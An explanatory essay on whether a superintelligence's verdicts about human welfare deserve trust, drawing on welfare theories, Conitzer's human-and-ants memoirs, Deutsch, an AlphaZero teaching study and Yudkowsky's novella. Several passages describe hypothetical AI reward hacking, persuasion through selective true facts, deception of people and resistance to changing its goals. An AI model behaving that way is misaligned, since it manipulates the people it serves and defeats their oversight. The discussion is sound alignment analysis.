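# Whether a superintelligence's judgement of what is good for people can be trusted

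## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive work. No such mind exists, but people who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked how far anyone should trust one. Part of that question concerns human welfare, or well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. For example, if a superintelligence studied human beings closely and said they would be better off without romantic jealousy, should people believe it?

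The suggestion that people would be better off without jealousy has some merit. Jealousy hurts, spoils otherwise good relationships, and occasionally leads to violence. Many people who have been badly jealous would gladly have avoided it. Some of them would still hesitate to lose the capacity altogether, perhaps because they suspect that someone who could not mind losing a partner to a rival does not love in quite the way they do. They may be wrong about that, or they may be right and the superintelligence may attach no importance to the difference.

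### Knowledge, imagination and values

Whether the superintelligence has correctly forecast how people would feel is a question of knowledge. Without jealousy, people would presumably have fewer sleepless nights and fewer quarrels, but couples might also drift apart sooner because nothing warned them that the bond was in trouble. In principle, researchers could find out by removing jealousy from some volunteers and following them for twenty years. A mind that had absorbed everything ever written about love, and could model a particular couple in detail, would probably predict the result better than the couple could. If the couple expect to feel cold, but a superintelligence with a long record of being right about such things predicts that they will feel relieved, they have a good reason to adopt its belief in place of their own. Philosophers call this epistemic deference.

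One question is whether the superintelligence has compared options that people cannot picture. Imagination here means the range of options and concepts a mind can represent and compare. Someone who tries to picture love without jealousy will probably picture their present relationship with one feeling removed, which looks like indifference. The superintelligence might be considering a form of attachment that nobody has ever had, with its own pleasures and kinds of loyalty, for which no language has a word. A six-year-old who finds adult romance disgusting is in a similar position to the person, and the child's disgust is poor evidence about whether romance is worth having. But a fraud with a bad proposal could make the same comparison and say "You would understand if you could see it", and the person could not inspect the option to find out whether that was true.

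Another question is whether the superintelligence would count as a loss what people would count as a loss. That depends on its values, meaning what it treats as good or bad in itself, rather than on its beliefs. Suppose the couple and the superintelligence agree on every prediction. After the change, the couple would have more pleasant days. They would also stop feeling singled out by each other in a way they now prize, and they would not miss it. The superintelligence gives no weight to the end of that feeling, since nobody would feel its absence. The couple think that not missing it is part of what would be so bad about losing it.

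Being far ahead on knowledge and imagination does not close this gap, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a mind reaches a verdict by listing the options, forecasting what each would bring, weighting each outcome, and picking the option with the highest total. Removing jealousy would give the couple 30 extra pleasant days a year but take away their sense of being singled out. The superintelligence then discovers an option nobody had thought of, a gentler change that would bring 20 extra days and leave that sense intact. Leaving everything alone scores zero. The superintelligence weighs only the days, so it prefers full removal by 30 to 20. The couple value the sense of being singled out as much as 50 pleasant days, so for them full removal scores minus 20 and the gentler change scores plus 20. Both sides used the same correct forecasts and the same complete list of options.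 Better forecasts would change the 30 and the 20, and more imagination would lengthen the list, but neither would supply the weight of 50 that the couple give to being singled out. The general form of this point is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

It is worth noticing that the couple still did well out of the exchange. They would never have thought of the gentler change themselves.

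In real cases, nobody can tell from a disagreement alone whether it comes from human ignorance or from foreign values, for two reasons. First, people often revise what they care about when they learn something. A man who is proud of his jealousy because he thinks it keeps his wife close may lose that pride when he learns that the jealousy drives her away. If he does, his "value" rested on a belief that the superintelligence could correct. Second, some philosophers hold that there are facts about what is good for people. If they are right, the couple's 50 could be mistaken in much the way that a forecast can, and a better mind might be better at spotting the mistake.

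Asking people after the change doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the couple have full removal and say a year later that they are delighted. That is decent evidence that the superintelligence forecast their feelings correctly, but much weaker evidence that they lost nothing important, because the change affected their judgement as well as what they were judging.

### What kind of mind, and how far off

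A superintelligence could surpass human beings in at least three ways. It might think as people do but thousands of times faster, consist of a vast number of ordinary minds working together, or think in ways that no human brain can. The first two kinds could become excellent forecasters and still imagine roughly the same sorts of lives that people already imagine. The claim that a superintelligence could see options beyond human reach is most plausible for the third kind.

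Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want or what is good for them. These aims can conflict. If people want to keep their jealousy but would be better off without it, a system that pursues their wants will leave it alone, while one that pursues their good will try to get rid of it. Engineers could fairly describe either system as aligned. Even successful alignment might not leave people in charge. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of principles, warns that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

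As of late 2026, no existing AI system is a superintelligence of the kind discussed here. AI systems have surpassed the best humans in some kinds of work, but nobody has shown that they have done so in nearly all. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it by working with Claude, the company's language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language). Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, took the result as a sign that superintelligence is on its way. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports his view that the remaining gaps are in specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes seriously the opposite possibility, that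 the ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. OpenAI describes superintelligence as still to come.

How mathematicians came to accept the proof shows what trust in a superior mind can look like under ideal conditions. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, far more than any person could read. But Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, and a small program can check each step of a Lean proof against basic logical axioms, so nobody had to take Claude's word for anything. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written that checker several times in different languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another. The conclusion did not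 surprise anyone either, since, as Understanding AI notes, mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true.

A superintelligence's verdict on jealousy would contradict what many people believe about their own lives, and there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to verify it. People might be able to check part of the reasoning, such as the statistics behind a forecast. But a proof checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from axioms people have already accepted, whereas an argument about welfare starts from the weights given to different considerations, which people dispute.

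### Three theories of welfare and the question of authority

Whether a verdict about welfare is true depends on what welfare is. Philosophers reserve the word for what is good for someone in itself. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), an overview from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, contrasts this with wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else. Beyond that there is little agreement. Theories of welfare are usually divided into three families, as they are in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. They differ over what makes a life go well, and therefore over who is in a position to know.

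According to hedonism, a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains, and nothing else matters in itself. This theory leaves the most room for an outside expert. People have a privileged view of how they feel now, so any expert would need their self-reports as data, but they have no such privilege about how they would feel in circumstances they have never lived through. What causes pleasure and pain is an empirical question, and the superintelligence is better than people at answering those. If hedonism is true, the verdict on jealousy depends only on a forecast of pleasure and pain, and the couple's sense of being singled out matters only as much as it adds to their enjoyment. But no forecast, however good, shows that hedonism is true, and a superintelligence that assumed it would have settled the question of values without argument.

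Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. In the standard version, a desire is satisfied when the thing wanted happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. A woman who wants a faithful husband does not have what she wants if he is secretly unfaithful, however content she is. These theories leave an outside expert the least room to judge what is good for someone, because the person's own wants set the standard. A superintelligence can still advise on means, for example by pointing out that a man's jealousy is wrecking the closeness he wants most. But on the simple version of the theory, it cannot tell him that closeness is the wrong thing to want.

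The simple version of desire theory still has trouble with jealousy. Removing jealousy would probably also remove some of the desires that go with it, including the desire to be a person who would mind. The change would frustrate desires people had beforehand, but it might frustrate none of the desires they have afterwards. A desire theorist has to say which set of desires matters, and the answer largely decides whether removing jealousy is good for people.

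Desire theories give the expert a second possible source of authority. They belong to a group called subjective theories. PhilPapers' *Well-Being*, an introduction to the literature, describes these as making a thing's goodness for someone depend on the attitudes that person has or would have under idealised conditions. If idealised attitudes count, the expert regains much of their authority, because few people know what they would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. A superintelligence might well claim to know this better than they do.

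Objective list theorists think that at least some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship, knowledge and achievement are common candidates. Jealousy is unlikely to be on anyone's list, but love may be, and then it matters whether love between partners requires the capacity to be jealous. If this theory is right, whose judgement has authority depends on how anyone comes to know what is on the list. If careful reasoning reveals it, roughly as in mathematics, the better reasoner should have the better list. If the list follows from facts about human nature, a superintelligence that had studied people closely would also be well placed to know it. But if people learn that love is good partly by loving someone, a mind that had never loved might lack the relevant evidence, and more intelligence of the ordinary kind would not obviously make up for it. Objective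 list theorists disagree about which of these is right.

*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticises the three-way division for omitting theories on which welfare is a relation people have to themselves or their own lives, such as endorsing the life they lead, and for using "hedonism" to cover several different ideas of happiness, among them tranquillity, a high balance of pleasure over pain, and satisfaction with life. Both objections bear on the question of authority. A superintelligence aiming at tranquillity would readily remove jealousy. One aiming at satisfaction with life would have to ask how people judge their lives as a whole, which gives them back some of the authority. The same text mentions a woman who is happy because she falsely believes that her husband adores her. On a theory that requires happiness to be authentic, she does not have well-being. A touch of jealousy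 might have led her to the truth, so on that theory removing it could leave her worse off in a way that no measure of her mood would detect.

### Informing, advising and acting

How much people need to trust a superintelligence's verdict also depends on what the superintelligence does with it. It might inform people by describing life without jealousy, including what they would lose. It might advise them to have their jealousy removed, or it might act and remove the jealousy itself.

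If the superintelligence only informs the couple, they can decide for themselves how much each outcome matters. They need its forecasts to be accurate and its account to be honest and reasonably complete, but they can use both even if its values are quite alien to them, as they did with the gentler change. If it gives advice, its recommendation already includes a judgement about how much each outcome matters. The couple would want to know whether that recommendation serves their ends or the superintelligence's own idea of a good life, and they may not be able to tell from the recommendation itself. They can still decline it, but they lose that protection if the superintelligence acts without asking. Overriding a person's choice for that person's own good is paternalism, and people accept some of it, mostly for children and in emergencies. Removing jealousy would be unusually hard to put right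 afterwards, because wanting the old feeling back might depend on the attachment that had gone.

In practice the lines between these are not firm. Somebody has to choose which facts to present, in what order and in what words, and a mind that could forecast the couple's feelings about jealousy could presumably also forecast which presentation would persuade them. It could then get the outcome it preferred by telling them only true things. A rule that it may only inform people would therefore restrain it less than it would restrain a human adviser.

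OpenAI wants people to keep control of the future, and it proposes instead to limit how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. They would reduce the danger that a superintelligence will act on its own judgements or steer people towards them. The drawback is that the same gap in ability would make its forecasts and unfamiliar options worth hearing about.

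## Humans serving ants: options the weaker mind cannot imagine

The couple in the jealousy example had not thought of the gentler change, but they understood it as soon as the superintelligence described it. A much more capable mind might also have options that people could not understand however well it explained them. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks this is likely. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), he argues that such options would make a superintelligence hard to instruct sensibly even if it were willing to obey. The piece is a chapter in Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli's *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

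No human author can give an example of an option that humans cannot imagine, because anything an author can describe is something a human has thought of. Conitzer gets round this by putting his readers in the position of the stronger mind. He writes seven short fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants, each under a different arrangement, and readers can see what the ants are missing.

He uses "aligned" to mean that the humans do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. This can differ from taking good care of the ants as humans understand it. He assumes that each arrangement works as designed and doesn't try to explain how ants could have set it up. He also assumes that the ants stay physically as they are, with no implants or altered brains, and makes the same assumption about people when he applies the analogy to AI.

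### Seven ways to serve an ant

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for ant colonies and throw spears at anteaters. They do these jobs well and never investigate anything else. When an infectious disease kills many ants, the humans don't know what to do because they never developed a theory of disease. They are not especially troubled either. The ants would presumably have wanted to survive the disease, but they could not have asked for medicine. The equivalent in AI is a system that does only the tasks its users know how to ask for.

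The natural remedy is to give the humans more freedom, which they have in the second memoir. They still get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters on a significant fraction of the land. The humans drop each anteater beside a colony and spear it there, since that is the most satisfying way to kill it, though occasionally an anteater eats many ants first. AI researchers call this reward hacking, where a system scores highly on whatever its training rewarded while defeating the purpose of the reward. Their standard example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips that turns every resource it can reach into paperclips. Conitzer thinks such examples mislead, because people can easily see what went wrong and feel they should have foreseen it. The ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards, because they cannot grasp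 what a farm is.

The farms also show how a gap in imagination can hide a difference in values. The humans want to kill anteaters, and the ants want not to be eaten. While all anteaters were wild, both aims called for the same behaviour. Once humans began farming anteaters, the aims called for different behaviour, but an ant would still see what looked like loyal service, because anteaters kept appearing and humans kept killing them. An ant that kept a record might notice that the number of anteaters had grown and conclude that it needed the humans even more.

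The humans lose some of their freedom again in the third and fourth memoirs. In the third, they may study whatever they like in their spare time but may act only in the old ways. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it. As the colonies collapse, the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time for research. A system might end up like this if engineers trained it to copy demonstrations, or forbade it to act on theories that people cannot follow. In the fourth memoir, the humans may only tell the ants what they have learned. They tell the ants where food and predators are, although an ant that knows where a predator is cannot always avoid it. They fail completely to explain infectious disease. Conitzer compares this with proposals for an AI that only answers questions, such as the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

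In the jealousy case, a superintelligence that only informs people seemed to require the least trust, because the couple could use its information while keeping their own values. Under the same arrangement in the fourth memoir, the ants keep all their authority over the decision but die of the fungus because they cannot take in the information.

Under the more subtle rule in the fifth memoir, the humans may act on theories that no ant could understand, provided that an ant would recognise the actions themselves. When they find an infected ant, they steer it away from the colony and keep other ants away from it. An ant can recognise being steered somewhere, even if it has no idea why. They may not make and spread an antifungal, because nothing in an ant's life resembles that. The quarantine helps for a while, but then the fungus gets through and many colonies collapse.

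People might well want a rule like this for a superintelligence, to prevent anything like the anteater farms. But it would rule out the best treatments along with the worst abuses, since both are unfamiliar. It may also fail to rule out the abuses, because harmful plans can consist of familiar actions. Conitzer points out that humans who still enjoyed killing anteaters could steer ants towards one and then spear it at the last moment, a plan made up entirely of steps the ants would recognise.

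In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything they like except alter what the ants hold sacred, above all the Ant Hill. Human scientists have covered Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and volcanoes. They plan to move the Earth one day as the sun changes. The ants survive, with no idea what a planet is. Some people would settle for a similar arrangement between humans and a superintelligence. Conitzer finds it odd to devote a galaxy to one species on one planet, and also worries that the ants might have liked to live on other planets even if this meant slightly different ant hills, which the arrangement doesn't allow. The arrangement also requires the protected concept to match something in the world. Conitzer mentions people who care what happens to ghosts, which puts an AI that knows there are no ghosts in a difficult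 position.

### The council and its question

The seventh memoir is by a lowly engineer of spaceships for ants. He helps accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decided that ants would probably want this if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago. It now interprets their behaviour and the little communication that is possible, though its members disagree about how. It has moved on to what ants would want in experiments like Schrödinger's, where quantum theory appears to leave a cat both alive and dead.

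Conitzer connects this memoir with approaches in which an AI is uncertain what people want and tries to learn it from their behaviour. The memoir also resembles coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

More evidence may not be enough to resolve the Council's difficulty. Questions about what someone would want if they knew more often have good answers. A woman who orders fish without knowing that it has gone off would have ordered something else had she known, and that one extra belief would not have made her a different person. An ant that understood relativity, however, would need language, a far larger memory, some notion of time as a quantity and probably some curiosity about the universe. An ant could be changed into such a creature in many ways, and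 one version might long to see the future of the colonies while another might think it monstrous to leave its own colony for a moment. Nothing about the actual ant determines which version's wishes should count as its own. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that understood the options would have to be different from what they are.

Conitzer considers what might happen if the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain. In his view, the Council would then be acting on its own conclusions about what is good for ants, which is not what people usually mean by alignment. A hedonist could agree and still see nothing wrong with what the Council does. If an ant's welfare depends only on pleasure and pain, the Council has found the right standard and never needed to know what an ant would think of relativity. Conitzer's argument is about following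 the wants of a weaker mind, so it does not show that a stronger mind could not know what is good for a weaker one.

No ant could conceive of the antifungal, yet it would be good for ants on almost any theory of welfare, because it helps them survive, which they already try to do, and survival lets them do everything else that ants do. Fast space travel would give them something they have never pursued and could not recognise as a benefit. If a superintelligence offered people an incomprehensible treatment for cancer, they could test it by giving it to some patients and seeing who survived. They would have no comparable way to test a claim that some incomprehensible new state of being was good for them.

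### Whether people could catch up

All this assumes that a superintelligence would be to people roughly what people are to ants. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have something more modest in mind, and he asks what might justify that view. He calls one possibility "not much further to go". An AI might become better than people at everything, yet understand each subject only slightly better than a very talented person could after a lifetime of studying only that subject. People could then still usefully weigh in on its decisions, with a lot of effort and help.

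He is sceptical, because human beings appeared very recently and it would be surprising if they had already come close to the limit of possible intelligence. He finds it more plausible that language and culture let people go on learning indefinitely, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that a human brain can learn everything important. He offers quantum physics as some evidence that it can't, since a century of work has produced little intuitive understanding of the subject.

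David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, holds that human beings are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can explain. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain is a universal computer, so apart from limits of speed and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run. People can add speed and memory by using the same technology that the faster mind uses. If some concepts required special equipment that humans lack, Deutsch says, that equipment would itself be a computer, and an artificial device could do its job.

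Deutsch had made a similar argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, against the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives Deutsch's answer, which is that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.

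If Deutsch is right, the comparison with ants fails. He thinks animals run sophisticated programs inherited in their genes and never create explanations. People do create them, and in his view a superintelligence could have no further ability of this kind that people lack. Patel objected that a cat can work out how to open a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping at the handle. If the cat has a limited form of creativity, human creativity might have limits too. Deutsch answered that the program that lets a cat jump onto a branch could also cope with a door handle.

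Examples like the cat seem unlikely to decide the matter. Deutsch himself acknowledges a more important difficulty, which is that computation needs time and memory. He writes for the Oxford Martin School that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object "provided it is given enough time and memory", and he told Patel that some problems would take longer to solve than the age of the universe. People have far less time than that. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day for 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words. If the shortest adequate explanation of some option ran to 10 billion words, that person would need nearly four lifetimes to read it once. A thousand readers could divide it up and finish in three months, but none of them would understand the whole explanation.

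Nobody knows how long such explanations would be, and perhaps all the important ones are short. But a decision may be needed before even a short one can be given, as it was with the ants' fungus.

Commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* raise further objections. One objection is that a limit on memory also limits which theories a mind can entertain, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Another is that a person with an endless notebook and endless time could work out an enormous number by following rules and still not understand what the result meant. A third commenter accepts that a version of themselves with added brain hardware might come to understand anything, but doubts that this future self could explain it to the present one, any more than an adult could explain to a kindergartner how group theory, a branch of abstract algebra, applies to semiconductors.

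The comment about the future self helps show where Deutsch and Conitzer disagree, and they disagree less than it seems. Deutsch allows people to extend their brains, while Conitzer assumes that they don't. People with extended brains could understand everything even if people as they are now would not. But if people have to extend their brains before they can judge whether a proposal is good for them, the extension might also change what they care about. Their approval would then be open to the same doubt as the couple's approval a year after they lost their jealousy.

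Deutsch's claim would still give people a reason to insist on an explanation. If he is right, a superintelligence that says people could not understand an option, even in principle, is either mistaken or dishonest. People could still ask for the first part of an explanation even if the superintelligence truthfully told them that the whole would take 400 years.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

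Chess provides some evidence of how well people can learn a machine's ideas. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could nevertheless recover many human chess concepts from its neural network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

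They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a list of numbers, or vector, called v. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in some position with a line that it judged worse. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for its activity at the same point in the worse one. The researchers looked for the v with the smallest total size (the sum of its entries, ignoring minus signs) such that

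v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The concept must be at least as present at every step of the good plan as at the matching step of the bad one. Keeping v small pushes most of its entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

This method produces many candidate concepts, including ones that people already know and ones that apply to only one position. The researchers looked for the useful ones by trying to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They chose an earlier version that picked the same move as the stronger version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe those concepts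 consistently better than patterns from human games did. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates were left.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They tried four puzzles for each concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles that involved the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them. One grandmaster went from 0 correct answers out of 12 to 5 out of 12. The others went from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

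One puzzle shows how strange AlphaZero's ideas could be. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, waited for the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time drew the pawn forward, which weakened the protection around the opponent's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

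Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it had only four players. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the training may have taught the players to look for odd moves in general rather than any particular concept. A comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none. The grandmasters also saw only concepts that another machine had already learned, so their success is little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level, encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy. The figure fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength.

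Even so, the grandmasters probably learned something from a mind that plays better than they do and thinks about the game differently. This is evidence against the idea that people can't understand any superhuman concept. It only partly supports Deutsch, because these were some of the best players alive and they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. An ordinary player would have to trust the champions' judgement that the ideas were good. Chess also has a fixed aim, so the grandmasters could judge even an unnatural-looking move by whether it helped to win. This makes AlphaZero's ideas more like the antifungal than like the ants' space travel.

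### A mind that has never felt anything

A machine might also surpass people unevenly. Conitzer discusses systems that are dangerous only because they are fast, or because they imitate people very well without much understanding. He also describes an AI that is vastly superior in every intellectual respect but has no access to what it is like to be human. This last case matters most for judging people's welfare.

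He draws on two well-known arguments. Frank Jackson imagined a brilliant colour scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red, and it seems that she learns something when she first does. Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, and argued that we cannot find out by learning how its sonar works. Philosophers still dispute what the colour scientist gains when she sees red. Some say she gains an ability, such as picturing red, but no new fact. On either view she lacked something before, and a machine could be in her position with jealousy, love and pain.

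Deutsch rejects the idea that such a barrier must be permanent. If some part of the brain is responsible for love, he told Patel, an artificial device could compute the same signals and chemical changes, and a person born without that part could feel love with the device installed. By the same reasoning, a machine could feel love too. This assumes that anything performing the right computation has the feeling, which people impressed by the colour scientist example may not accept. Even if they did, the argument would show only that a machine could be capable of love, and a particular superintelligence might never have had the relevant parts.

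Such a machine could still predict what people will say about their feelings and what they will do, just as the colour scientist could predict who will call a tomato red. Conitzer suggests that people might supply the missing information, either at the start or as they go along. This seems workable for ordinary jealousy, which many people could describe, but it would not help with a form of attachment that nobody has ever had. The machine might design one and correctly describe its effects on the brain. But it would have neither people's reports nor its own experience to learn from, so the first couple to try it would know something about it that the machine did not.

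## Three Worlds Collide: kind aliens who would abolish human pain

A mind could have strong feelings, care about people and understand them fairly well, and still want to change them in ways they would dread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, imagined such minds in his novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). He wrote it partly to illustrate points in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.

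The story takes place more than five centuries from now. A human starship visits an exploding star and meets two alien ships. The first belongs to the Babyeaters, who have hundreds of children per couple and eat almost all of them, alive and conscious. They regard this as the heart of morality. The humans are still arguing about whether to stop the Babyeaters when the other ship makes contact. It belongs to the Superhappies, who love everyone they meet. They have much better technology than humans and seem to think 15 to 30 times as fast.

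### What the Superhappies offer

The Superhappies value honesty, peace and pleasure, above all the pleasures of sex and childbirth. They don't joke or write fiction, because both involve stating things one doesn't believe. Once they had the technology, they removed bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict from their own lives, so presumably they have no jealousy either. They feel what they know others are feeling, so human suffering pains them. When they learn about the Babyeaters' children, most of their crew become too distressed to work.

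Their spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd, asks humanity to repair itself as her species did. Akon, the human commander, objects that people have chosen to live as they do. She answers that she gives this choice less weight than he does, and that human children have not made it. A child in pain, she says, does not reflect on what pain means and only wants it to stop. Akon has no good reply, and he later wonders why human doctors only partly numb the area when a ten-year-old breaks a finger.

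She then proposes a bargain in which all three species change. Babyeater children would become conscious only after the age at which their parents eat them. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would also start having extra infants and eating most of them before they became conscious. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies would learn to enjoy more complex pleasures, as long as they lost little pleasure overall, and would acquire a sense of humour and make art that humans like. They would also give humans a form of shared feeling that no human language has a word for.

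Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In *Normal Ending*, Akon accepts the aliens' terms. A quarter of his crew kill themselves when they learn the terms, and on Earth many parents kill their children and then themselves. When the Superhappies arrive, Akon pinches his arm hard to feel pain one last time, weeps, and lives happily ever after. In the other ending, the Confessor, an officer whose job is to keep the crew sane, knocks Akon out and takes command. The crew destroy the star that links the aliens' territory to Earth, killing themselves and most of the fifteen billion people who live near it.

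Yudkowsky said the second ending would be the true one only if a reader thought of a way out before he posted the first. In the discussion of *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter containing the bargain, a reader did suggest blowing up that star, but was unsure about actually doing it and was not entirely opposed to the aliens' offer.

### What is in dispute

The two sides agree about most of the facts. Both know that children in pain beg for it to stop, and that a civilisation can thrive without pain. Akon expects that people won't be miserable after the change and will still have art, stories and love. He reflects that he has gone whole hours without pain and did not find it so bad.

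They do have some factual matters left to settle. Readers raised two in the discussion of *The Super Happy People*, the chapter that introduces the aliens. One mentioned leprosy and congenital insensitivity to pain, conditions in which people fail to notice injuries because they don't hurt. Another offered a better argument than the one Akon makes to the Lady 3rd, which is that since her people suffer in sympathy with others, they must also think that pain is sometimes preferable to pleasure. She replies that the suffering is a by-product of a general ability to feel what others feel. Her people saw no need to complicate that ability, but they would change it if they met a species they could not repair. The reader pointed out that humans could say much the same about pain, since it is connected to things they value and they don't know how to remove it without damaging those things. The Superhappies'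 first message to humanity was a pornographic film that got human childbirth badly wrong, so people had reason to doubt that the aliens knew how either.

The Superhappies would eventually be able to answer objections about the side effects of removing pain. Suppose they replaced it with an alarm that doesn't hurt, and showed with volunteers that love, courage and ambition survived. Anyone who had objected only to the side effects should then agree to the change. The ship's pilot would still refuse, because he thinks it would make people inhuman. He and the Lady 3rd would then disagree only about whether a life without pain, embarrassment or heartbreak lacks anything worth having.

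A hedonist should side with the Superhappies. A desire theorist has to decide whose desires count. The Lady 3rd in effect counts the children's desires and discounts the adults' wish to live in a world with pain, because the children don't share the philosophies behind that wish. An objective list theorist might side with Akon if the list includes love and love requires the possibility of being hurt.

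One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested a compromise in which people's capacity for pain would be off by default, but they could turn it on. This would meet the Lady 3rd's concern for children while leaving adults a choice. Adults who chose pain would still cause the Superhappies pain, but she has already said that her people could alter their sympathy if necessary. Neither side looked for a better bargain, but one may therefore have been available despite their different values, much as the couple in the jealousy example could have had the gentler change.

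Whether human suffering is bad enough to justify such drastic treatment may depend on who is judging. One commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, the science-fiction writer Peter Watts's post about the novella, objected to calling suffering "mild" or "extreme". Two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall for some people and a severe hardship for Bill Gates. Anyone who calls the Superhappies oversensitive assumes that the human level of suffering is the normal one. The same objection applies to the Superhappies, who treat their own level as normal.

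People's approval after the change would be no better a guide than the couple's approval after losing their jealousy. Akon foresees that the survivors will regret the suicides far more once they think more like Superhappies. They will also regret not having eaten the dead infants, because by then they will share some of the Babyeaters' tastes.

### Why intelligence need not bring the same values

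The Superhappies are more intelligent than the humans but want different things. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends in *Superintelligence* (2014), allows for minds like theirs.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Suppose a machine's only final goal, the one thing it wants for its own sake, is to make paperclips. It would get better at making them as it became more intelligent. It might work out in great detail what makes people happy, which could help it bargain with them or deceive them. If it considered adopting human happiness as a goal, it would predict that the change would lead it to make fewer paperclips, and its present goal would give it a reason not to change. It could go on wanting paperclips without making any mistake in prediction or planning.

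Bostrom qualifies the thesis, according to *Superintelligence 9*, a set of reading group notes on his book. He allows that very simple minds may be unable to hold some goals, and that a mind with desires about its own intelligence might change that intelligence. He also thinks people could sometimes predict a superintelligence's motives from its designers' aims, the minds it descends from, or what almost any goal would require, such as staying in existence. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it does not show that a superintelligence is likely to disagree with people, but it does mean that nobody can infer good values from intelligence alone.

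Some members of the reading group doubted that real minds have fixed final goals. One asked the group to imagine a man with a severe intellectual disability who wants little beyond food, sleep, sex and freedom from pain, but faintly wishes to be more than he is. Magic then makes him a genius. It is hard to believe that he would still want so little. Another member replied that the man may always have had other goals but been unable to pursue them. Either way, the example suggests that understanding can enlarge what a mind cares about, but it gives no reason to think that a human and a very different mind would come to care about the same things.

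### How much depends on a single missing value

Yudkowsky thinks aliens would be unlikely to want what humans want. On his account, natural selection gave people many separate wants, such as for friends, play, fairness and sweet food, rather than the single goal of having as many descendants as possible. Each want helped their ancestors to reproduce in the circumstances of the time, and different circumstances would have produced different wants. The Superhappies use one biological system for both heredity and thought, so they exchange thoughts when they have sex, and that exchange is what they mean by love. One of them weeps on learning that humans have nothing like it.

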